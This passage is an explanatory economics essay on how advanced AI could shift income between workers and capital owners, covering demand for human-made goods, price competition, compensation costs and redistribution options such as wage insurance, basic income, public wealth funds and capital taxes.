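satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human-made ones. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 points of satisfaction and human-made goods at most 1, so people could live very well without the human kind. But machines can multiply, while the number of people stays about the same. The table keeps L at 1 and lets K grow. Prices follow the value of one more unit, because consumers would otherwise switch their spending.

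| Machine-made goods per person | Value of one more machine-made good | Value of one more human-made good | Machine-made goods that one human-made good buys | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.37 | 810 | 99% |

In one example, almost all spending at first goes to machine-made goods. Once people have plenty of them, doubling the quantity cuts the price by much more than half, so total spending on them falls. Both labor's share of income and the purchasing power of wages then rise sharply. Trammell told Patel that better AI could take a smaller share of spending because its price falls in this way. He described Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing, as the value of computation halving every 18 months.

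Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that many ordinary jobs already have this human element. Imas, a University of Chicago professor who also leads research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, calls these jobs the relational sector. The sector includes teaching, nursing, therapy, child care and hospitality, and it employs nearly 50 million Americans, close to a third of all workers. Starbucks, for instance, automated much of its coffee-making, then reversed course and hired more baristas per store after concluding that customers stayed for the hospitality.

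Good evidence shows that richer people spend more on services. Dartmouth's *New Study Finds That Income, Not Prices, Drives the Economy* (2021) summarizes research by Diego Comin and colleagues, who found that as people grow richer, they shift their spending from food and manufactured goods toward services such as health and education. According to Imas, Comin and colleagues attribute more than three quarters of the historical shift between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. In 2022 the top fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

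This doesn't show that people pay for the human element itself. Spending on education and health may have risen because nobody knew how to provide them without people. Imas and Graelin Mandel tested the preference more directly by having people bid real money for art prints. The price of a human-made print was 44 percent higher when only one copy existed than when there were many, compared with 21 percent higher for an AI-made print. But art prints are a luxury valued for their rarity, so the result is weak evidence of what parents would pay for a human math teacher. Imas acknowledges that economists lack the necessary data, and proposes asking people what they would pay for the same service with and without a person doing one part of it.

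Trammell doubts that such preferences will be strong enough in the end. The table above assumes a fixed range of machine-made goods, but inventors keep adding new ones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly everything on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Even now, arts, entertainment and recreation account for 1.1 percent of American GDP, and wages in that sector for less than 0.6 percent. Coca-Cola's maker could limit the supply of Coca-Cola Original to keep it valuable, but the drink still fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth because other companies kept inventing new drinks.

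Customers' limited time also constrains demand for human services. A concert or a human-guided hike takes hours that people could spend on something else, and if machines made the alternatives good enough, many people wouldn't want the human version even for free. A small group of very rich owners can attend only so many recitals, so the relational sector needs many customers with money to spend. If wages elsewhere collapsed, it would lose those customers.

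Imas replies that singers are the wrong comparison, because care and education are already large and will become more personal as AI takes over their paperwork. He claims only that the labor share won't fall to zero, not that it will hold steady. This is a much weaker claim than the table suggests, and easier to defend. Joachim Hubmer's research, which both economists cite, supports it. Richer American households do spend a larger part of their budgets on labor-intensive goods, but new uses for capital have more than offset this in recent decades, and the labor share has fallen. This evidence makes a recovery in the labor share less likely than Trammell's conclusion that the preference will slow the fall without reversing it.

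### Price competition and consumer gains

AI could also benefit people as customers. Suppose an insurer pays $100 to have a person process a claim, and AI could do it for $10 of computing. Switching to AI would save the economy $90, and competition among insurers would determine how much of that reaches customers.

| | One AI supplier | Many AI suppliers, one insurer | Many AI suppliers, many insurers |
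|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the AI's work | $99 | $10 | $10 |
| AI supplier's profit | $89 | 0 | 0 |
| Insurer's extra profit | $1 | $90 | 0 |
| Customers' savings | 0 | 0 | $90 |

Customers get the gain only if AI suppliers compete with each other and the firms that use AI do too. The person who used to process the claim loses $100 whoever gets the gain. If she is one of 1,000 customers who share the savings equally, she gets nine cents back.

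Buyers have historically received most of the benefit of new technology. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2 percent of the value of their innovations since 1948, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers. But that is an average, and 2 percent of a very large gain can still make a few people extremely rich. Imas contrasts electricity, which enriched its users more than the power companies, with social media, where the platforms kept most of the profit.

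AI prices so far look more like electricity prices. Stanford's AI Index reported in 2025 that the price of using a model that scores as well on a standard test as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. This is the price of a fixed level of ability, though, and businesses usually want newer models that can do more.

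Much depends on open models, which anyone can download and run. Imas points out that if they stay six to nine months behind the best private models, everyone will soon have access to whatever the leading companies build. No company could then charge high prices for long. But Patel says models may learn from the work they do for customers. A company with more customers would then improve its models faster, and its lead could become permanent.

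Competition among the companies that make models also doesn't lower the price of everything they need. If chips, electricity and land are scarce, their owners can collect the profits instead, and the rising rent on H100 chips suggests that this has been happening. Trammell warns that tougher competition leaves companies less room to slow down for safety. He suggests that a leading company with widely held shares could spread the profits without a close race, although share ownership today is concentrated.

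Trammell also thinks that if AI were productive enough to replace many workers, returns on investment would be high and prices would be falling, so even a little money saved now would buy a lot later. This would help people close to retirement who own shares, but not the many Americans who own none. Falling prices may also do little for people whose main expense is rent, because land doesn't get cheaper when computing does.

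### Whose pay the arguments protect

| Argument | Average wage | Labor share | Today's knowledge workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottlenecks | Protected while some necessary tasks need people | Protected in the long run, if machines never learn those tasks | Only if the bottleneck is part of their own job |
| Comparative advantage | Protected only if computing power stays scarce and leaves people enough land and energy | Not protected | Some work, with no guarantee about pay |
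| Human-made goods | Probably supported | Falls more slowly | Those whose clients want to deal with a person |
| Price competition | Buys more | Partly protected, because profits are lower | Gain only as customers |

Knowledge workers do worst in the last column because most of the arguments require them to change jobs. The forum post *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that comparative advantage could still leave workers with only a few tasks at a fraction of today's pay. It also argues that most workers probably lack the judgment and inside knowledge that would make them valuable partners for AI.

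Workers could stay well paid if people still do part of each job. Imas gives the example of a doctor who hands her paperwork and phone calls to AI but delivers the diagnosis and supports the patient herself. If patients pay more for that conversation, the job survives and may improve. Lawyers are also protected because clients pay them partly to take responsibility for the advice, and the law requires a license to give it. Trammell expects such rules to disappear eventually, since political systems that rely on AI may outcompete those that don't.

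Trammell adds that bottlenecks could also become a reason not to employ people. Firms now hesitate to automate nine tenths of a job if AI would do that part worse than a person. Once AI is faster and more reliable, a firm might refuse to give a person the last tenth, because they would slow down everything else.

Before that point, office workers may drift into jobs that pay less, which Imas thinks could be one of the worst outcomes politically. Governments would treat a sudden rise in unemployment of 2 or 3 percentage points as a national emergency and respond quickly, as they did in the pandemic. But if accountants slowly become care workers on lower pay, as telephone operators moved into worse jobs over twenty years, the unemployment rate may hardly change, and governments may see no reason to act.

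## What it would cost to share the gains, and by what means

Governments that wanted to share the gains would first have to choose a goal. The least ambitious aim is to leave workers as a group no poorer than they would have been without AI. In his September 2026 Marginal Revolution post, Tabarrok calculates what that would cost.

### Keeping total labor income on the no-AI path

Tabarrok assumes that without AI, real GDP per person grows by 2 percent a year and workers receive 60 percent of it. If AI makes GDP grow faster, the labor share can fall in proportion before workers as a group lose anything. After ten years they break even at

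labor share = 60% × (1.02 ÷ (1 + growth with AI))^10

At 5 percent growth, GDP is 34 percent above the no-AI path and the break-even share is about 45 percent. At 10 percent growth, GDP is more than twice its no-AI level and the break-even share falls to 28 percent. If workers receive less than the break-even share, they need a transfer equal to the gap, as a percentage of GDP. Tabarrok calculates this transfer for three stylized views of AI. The last column of the table adds the transfer that would keep workers' share of the larger economy at 60 percent.

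| View | Growth a year | Labor share after ten years | Transfer to stay on the no-AI path | Transfer to keep 60% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist, following Acemoglu | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP | 3.4% |
| Optimist, such as Tabarrok himself | 4.1% | 51.4% | None | 8.6% |
| Techno-optimist, following Amodei | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP | 37.1% |

In the techno-optimist's case, AI displaces three quarters of labor income. A transfer of 5.3 percent of GDP makes up the loss but does not share the gains equally. If output starts at 100, it reaches 259 after ten years, and workers receive 59 in wages and 14 in transfers. Without AI, workers would have earned the same total of 73, but owners would have received 49 instead of 186.

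Tabarrok also pairs each forecast of the labor share with the same people's forecast of growth, but they could be right about one and wrong about the other. If the labor share fell to 45 percent, the transfer would be about zero at 5 percent growth, 4 percent of GDP at 4 percent growth, 9 percent at 3 and 15 percent at 2. At 2 percent growth, AI adds no output, so owners gain what workers lose, and fully compensating workers would take the owners' entire gain. Tabarrok points out that redistribution is hardest when growth is weak.

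With the same AI, the cost of compensating workers can vary widely depending on how scarce capital is. In Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, workers as a group need no transfer. When the researchers reran the scenario with scarcer capital, workers fell short of the no-AI path by about 8 percent of GDP.

Tabarrok adds that a transfer of 5 percent of GDP doesn't have to mean 5 percent more in taxes. Federal payroll taxes raise about 6 percent of GDP, and the government could replace them with a consumption tax, which people who live off capital would pay too. But this swap would help less if labor's share of GDP fell sharply, which is when workers would need it most. Payroll taxes raise 6 percent of GDP because workers receive about 60 percent of GDP. At a labor share of 22.9 percent, the same tax rates would raise only about 2.3 percent, so abolishing them would cover less than half of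 the 5.3 percent transfer. Workers would also pay part of the new consumption tax.

### Compensating the workers who lose

Tabarrok treats workers as one group, and he acknowledges that some occupations could still suffer big losses. In the extreme scenario, knowledge workers' total pay is 31 percent below the no-AI path, while other workers gain nearly the same amount. Making up the knowledge workers' loss would take about 9 percent of GDP, according to Korinek and colleagues, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined. If output without AI were 100, workers would receive 60, and knowledge workers, who are 62 percent of the workforce, would receive about 37 of that:

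0.31 × 37 ≈ 11.5, and 11.5 ÷ 132.4 ≈ 9%

After paying for this, the rest of the economy would still be more than 20 percent better off.

In the harsher case that Korinek and colleagues describe, with heavy displacement, smaller savings and scarce capital, compensation would use up 84 percent of the GDP gain.

| No-AI output = 100 | Extreme scenario | Heavy displacement, scarce capital |
|---|---|---|
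| Extra output | 32.4 | 7.2 |
| Loss to knowledge workers | 11.5 | 6.0 |
| Loss as a share of extra output | 36% | 84% |
| Left for everyone else | 20.9 | 1.2 |

The transfer in the right-hand column is the smaller of the two as a share of GDP, at under 6 percent, but it would be much harder to fund because the government would have to find and tax nearly every dollar that AI had added.

### What growth does for the US budget

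Faster growth also raises tax revenue. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the government takes 30 percent of wages and 15 percent of capital income, and that output starts at 100. In the techno-optimist's case, revenue after ten years would be 48, compared with 29 without AI. The extra 19 would more than cover the transfer of 14 if the government spent it on nothing else. In the pessimist's case, revenue would be slightly lower than without AI, and workers would need a transfer of about 3.

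About three quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from labor, according to Brookings. ITIF nevertheless doubts that AI will destroy the tax base, and has estimated how far labor's share of income would have to fall before revenue fell too. At the tax rates above, that depends mostly on growth. After ten years of 5 percent growth, labor's share could drop to about 20 percent before revenue fell below what it would have been without AI. With 3 percent growth, labor's share could drop only to about 45 percent.

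In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimate how AI would affect federal debt if Congress changed nothing. They build on official projections, in which the debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, against projection |
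|---|---|---|---|---|
| All gain equally | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | −39% of GDP |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | Top fifth | −49% |
| Jobs lost, new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | Top fifth | About −49% |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the top fifth | −49% |

In the last scenario, GDP after 30 years is 35 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, compared with 16 percent in the other three. The debt still falls no further than in the second and third scenarios, because Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of about 15 percent on the extra capital income, while the rate on the top fifth's income in general is 25.9 percent. If wages and capital income in the top fifth both rose, the debt would be lower by 94 percent of GDP instead of 49 percent.

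Federal spending that grows more slowly than the economy accounts for 30 points of the 39-point improvement in the first scenario. Social Security, for example, raises retirees' benefits in line with prices, not wages. So the budget improves mainly because the government doesn't pass on the growth. Dynan and colleagues think the improvement may be partly illusory, since Congress has historically kept most spending categories roughly stable relative to GDP.

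### Wage insurance and retraining

The cheapest kind of help is support for people between jobs. American unemployment insurance generally pays about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. The program already exists, and workers don't have to prove that AI caused their layoff. But payments stop when a worker takes a new job, even if it pays badly.

Wage insurance covers part of that loss. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers displaced by imports, paid people aged 50 and over half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Its authorization lapsed in 2022. Someone who went from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 one would have received $5,000 a year, or $10,000 over two years. By Davis and von Wachter's estimates of lost earnings after a mass layoff, that would replace only a fourteenth to a seventh of the loss.

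Its effect on employment is more encouraging. Benjamin Hyman and colleagues used the age limit to compare workers who qualified with similar workers who didn't. Those who qualified were more likely to have a job soon afterwards, and their long-run earnings were about the same. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) cites American evidence that the program pays for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher income tax revenue. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

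Retraining has a mixed record. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of programs that screen applicants, train them for industries where local employers are hiring, and help them with practical problems. Participants' earnings rose substantially and stayed higher. These programs served mainly low-wage workers, and screening selects people likely to succeed, so the results may not apply to a laid-off accountant in her fifties. Training under Trade Adjustment Assistance raised earnings for years, but the gain had faded by the end of a decade, possibly because technology had changed again. As a share of GDP, the United States spends less than a fifth as much on training and job services as the average rich country.

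These programs all depend on employers somewhere hiring. Dynan and colleagues consider them for the scenario in which new jobs emerge, and add public jobs, earlier retirement and cash payments for the scenario in which they don't. Shorter working weeks are another way to spread the remaining work. Tabarrok told Lichtenberg that American working hours fell by about 40 percent after 1870, from nearly 3,000 a year to about 1,800, without a matching rise in unemployment. Tabarrok also thinks the working week could halve under many AI scenarios while hourly pay rose above what it would be without AI. But the historical decline averaged about a third of a percent a year, and halving hours in a decade would mean cutting them by 7 percent a year.

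### Cash for everyone

A universal basic income would pay everyone a regular sum whether or not they work. Dynan and colleagues estimate that $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than $5 trillion. That is about a sixth of GDP, or nearly all federal spending apart from defense and interest. The cost is so much higher than Tabarrok's 5.3 percent or the 9 percent in the extreme scenario because most of the money would go to people who have lost nothing. Many of them would pay it back in higher taxes, so the net transfer would be smaller. If the basic income replaced existing benefits, money would shift from poor households to middle-income ones and from families with children to people without them.

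Compensating only the losers would be cheaper, but officials would have to identify them. That's hard when a company may have closed an office because of AI, weak sales or both, and when some of the losers are graduates whom nobody hired.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue that a basic income works in a fully automated economy only if it rises with capital income. If output grows by 10 percent a year, a payment fixed at 10 percent of today's output will be worth less than 4 percent of output after ten years.

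There is also evidence that money doesn't replace everything a job provides. In an experiment in a refugee camp, paid work improved people's mental well-being more than the same kind of cash support alone, and two thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a time without pay. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti reports on a survey of 12,000 Americans who imagined robots doing almost any job better and more cheaply than people. About 67 percent thought a world without traditional jobs would be mostly bad. When asked how to provide income in such a world, 39 percent chose a public job for anyone who wanted one and 31 percent chose a monthly payment to everyone. Dynan and colleagues think care for children and older people would suit public jobs, because demand is growing and many of the tasks need little training or equipment.

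### Owning part of the capital

The government could give people capital instead of taxing it every year. A public fund could hold shares for everyone, or each person could have an account. The idea has support across the political spectrum. In May 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered the state to explore "universal basic capital", ZNetwork reports.

Dynan and colleagues see three advantages of public share ownership over a higher tax on profits. A future Congress could cut a tax more easily than it could give away shares. People may regard dividends as earnings rather than charity. And companies work hard to reduce their taxable profits, but not to reduce what they pay shareholders, so a public shareholder would be harder to underpay.

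A fund that earned 5 percent a year and paid all of it out would need $300,000 per person to pay everyone $15,000 a year. For about 340 million Americans, that is roughly $100 trillion, or three fifths of all the wealth American households now own. A fund that started small could reach that size only if AI raised share prices enormously or the fund had a very long time to grow. Anthropic wants to extend the federal accounts that children receive at birth to adults in jobs exposed to AI, but accepts that such accounts grow slowly and can't compensate for jobs lost soon.

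The government also has to acquire the shares. If it borrows to buy them, it gains only if they return more than the interest on its debt. If it demands shares from AI companies alone, it has to define an AI company. If it buys only listed shares, it misses much of the value that AI startups gain before they go public. In *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, economist Dean Baker objects to giving the government a direct role in private businesses, and accuses President Trump of using his existing powers to enrich his family. Allowing the fund to buy only a broad index would reduce the risk of such abuse, but Congress could later change the rule.

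### Who pays a tax on capital?

Trammell and Patel conclude that under full automation, a progressive global tax on capital would be almost the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. If the tax weren't global, owners could move their machines to wherever it was lowest. Albrecht replies that owners could also escape the tax by saving less, and that workers would then bear the cost.

Suppose savers invest only if they earn 5 percent a year after tax, and machines lose 5 percent of their value each year. Without a tax, capital then has to earn 10 percent of its price each year. If the government taxes the return after depreciation at 20 percent, savers invest less until capital is scarce enough to earn 11.25 percent, which leaves them 5 percent after depreciation and tax. The table shows the long-run result if workers always receive 60 percent of output.

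| | No tax | 20% tax on the return |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 92.4 |
| Wages | 60 | 55.5 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 4.1 |
| Wages plus revenue | 60 | 59.6 |

Even if workers received all the revenue, they would be slightly worse off, and savers would earn the same return as before. Albrecht adds that the damage is greater if machines can easily replace workers, because firms then cut their capital more sharply when it becomes more expensive. Trammell and Patel expect machines to replace workers easily and capital to multiply and move freely, so the assumptions behind their fears about inequality also weaken their remedy.

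The objection holds for investment that earns only the return its investors need, but AI's profits may be much higher. A company with a dominant model could earn far more than the 5 percent its investors needed, and taxing the excess wouldn't stop the investment. Dynan and colleagues assume that about half of AI's capital income comes from such excess profits or from existing assets. Savings also probably respond less to returns than in the example, so owners would bear part of the tax. If labor's share of income approached zero, there would be little wage income left for the tax to reduce. The tax would still slow growth, but people would live on the revenue.

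Consumption taxes avoid discouraging investment, which may be why economists who disagree about much else support them. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) propose using them to finance a basic income. *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, also recommends taxing AI fortunes when people spend them. But the richest people spend little of their income. A 20 percent tax on spending would take 2 percent of the income of a family that reinvests 90 percent of it, and 10 percent from one that reinvests half. Exempting moderate spending would help, but the first family's fortune would keep growing almost untouched, along with any political influence it buys.

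Some proposals would tax computing power or the use of AI directly, but AI spending is currently too small for such a tax to fund large transfers. Cato Institute (2026) cites an optimistic forecast of $1.4 trillion in AI spending next year. A 10 percent tax on that would raise $140 billion, or less than half a percent of GDP, even if nobody reduced their spending. But the large transfers in these calculations would become necessary only in an economy where AI generated far more income.

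Growiec and colleagues expect the type of tax to matter more as AI improves. In their model, software and hardware are complements, and software improves faster, so hardware becomes the scarce input. Nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computers and robots, so a tax on AI software alone would reach a shrinking part of it. They add that a country where foreigners own the machines has little capital income to share, because the gains go abroad.

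### Changing the rules of the market

Baker rejects the idea that government should let the market distribute income and then correct the result. In a commentary for CEPR, a progressive think tank in Washington, he argues that "there is no natural market distribution", because governments write the rules under which people earn money. AI companies can make huge profits because patents and copyright stop others from copying their work. Baker expects that if all AI software and the designs of the computers it runs on were free to copy, competition would make AI cheap and pass the gains to customers.

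Baker would also raise the minimum wage in line with productivity, as the United States used to. If that had continued, the minimum would now be over $24 an hour. Overtime pay could start after 36 or 32 hours a week instead of 40.

The Economic Policy Institute similarly argues that technology has been good for American workers overall and that their slow wage growth since 1979 has other causes. If so, better rules could help them a lot. But a higher minimum wage works only for jobs that AI can't do more cheaply. If software can process a claim for $15 and a clerk costs $12, raising the clerk's pay to $24 gives the firm a reason to automate. Free software also wouldn't stop the owners of scarce chips, land and electricity from taking part of the gain.

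Baker also points out that people can't consistently fear both that AI will take all the jobs and that the country will be too poor to support its retirees, because a world that needs few workers can easily produce enough for older people. Estimates by Dynan and colleagues suggest that he is too relaxed about public debt, though, because it keeps growing relative to GDP in all four of their scenarios. The government might not have the money to support retirees even though the country would be rich enough to do so.

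### Steering AI toward helping workers

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, want companies to shift toward building AI that makes people's skills more valuable, above all AI that creates new tasks for people. They also object that American tax law favors buying machines over employing people. The federal tax on returns from new equipment is about 6 percent, according to figures cited by Dynan and colleagues, while payroll taxes alone add roughly 15 percent to the cost of a worker.

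The model behind Anthropic's scenarios can be used to estimate what steering would achieve. The extreme scenario assumes that AI creates no new tasks. The table compares it with a version in which one new task appears for every two that AI automates, about the rate in recent decades, all else equal. The figures assume that all displaced workers have found jobs, so the middle column differs from the published results for 2030.

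| Against the no-AI path | No new tasks | One new task for every two automated |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +43% | +26% |
| Average wage | +6.5% | +16.5% |
| Labor share | 45% | 55% |

The average wage rises much more with new tasks, even though output rises less because firms build fewer machines. Steering therefore redistributes income without a transfer, but it reduces growth somewhat. A government that could move money freely would do better to forgo steering and share the higher output. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue in *Steering Technological Progress* that steering is more beneficial when the alternatives work less well. They also find that its benefits decline once technology has made labor cheap enough, after which transfers become the better tool.

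In practice, nobody knows in advance which AI systems will create new tasks for workers. A tool that helps nurses diagnose patients may expand their work, or it may let hospitals employ fewer of them. Taxing workers and machines equally is easier because officials don't have to make that prediction. Governments also buy a lot of health care and education, so they could pay for AI that helps nurses and teachers.

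### The companies' proposals and the politics

Anthropic's framework links its proposals to the unemployment rate:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for companies that retain workers |
| About 10% | Automatic extension of unemployment insurance, monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out, possible rules to slow displacement |
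| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, perhaps with new taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use, and a public wealth fund |

The proposals are most specific where they would cost AI companies least. For the worst case, Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share but "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". It would support slowing displacement only if the rules applied to every company, because a company that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others.

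Unemployment is also a weak trigger. If wages adjusted immediately, even the extreme scenario would not reach the lowest tier, because knowledge workers would lose pay instead of jobs. Anthropic recommends also watching wages, labor force participation and the labor share, but does not say what levels should lead to action.

OpenAI has proposed shorter working weeks, public wealth funds and a modernized tax system. Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* that companies can't settle in advance how to share the gains. He says people who are losing out usually have to force the powerful into a social contract, and nobody yet knows how large the losses will be. He wants AI companies to focus instead on publishing data on AI use and building indicators of displacement, so that affected people can negotiate with good information.

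He expects a real backlash if unemployment rises by two percentage points and the public blames AI, because voters would be angry at being shut out of a booming economy. Voters had not reached that point in May 2026. According to Hall's polling evidence, which Saunders summarizes in *AIPolitics 15*, AI wasn't among Americans' 20 most important issues. In one poll that let people name their own top concern, under 1 percent named anything related to AI.

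Hall's two-point threshold is a hypothesis, but it implies that the likelier outcomes could fail to trigger a political response. Unemployment would have to reach about 6 percent, and it reaches 4.6 percent in Anthropic's substantial scenario and 11.9 percent in the extreme one. In the substantial scenario, knowledge jobs shrink and owners' income rises by about 19 percent, but voters might never demand compensation.

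Growth doesn't seem to make voters more generous. Median personal income in the United States, adjusted for inflation, is more than 50 percent higher than it was half a century ago, yet Dynan and colleagues find little support for higher taxes or lower benefits. The large tax cuts of 2017 and 2025 made incomes less equal. Korinek and colleagues know of no case in which new technology led to transfers as large as their 9 percent.

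Measuring first, as Hall advises, would delay capital accounts and public funds, which need many years to grow. Workers may also have less power to demand a share once firms can do without them. Acting early risks spending money on a problem that turns out to be small. Some steps are cheap enough to justify that risk, such as modernizing the computer systems that pay unemployment benefits, which could not keep up with the number of claims during the pandemic.
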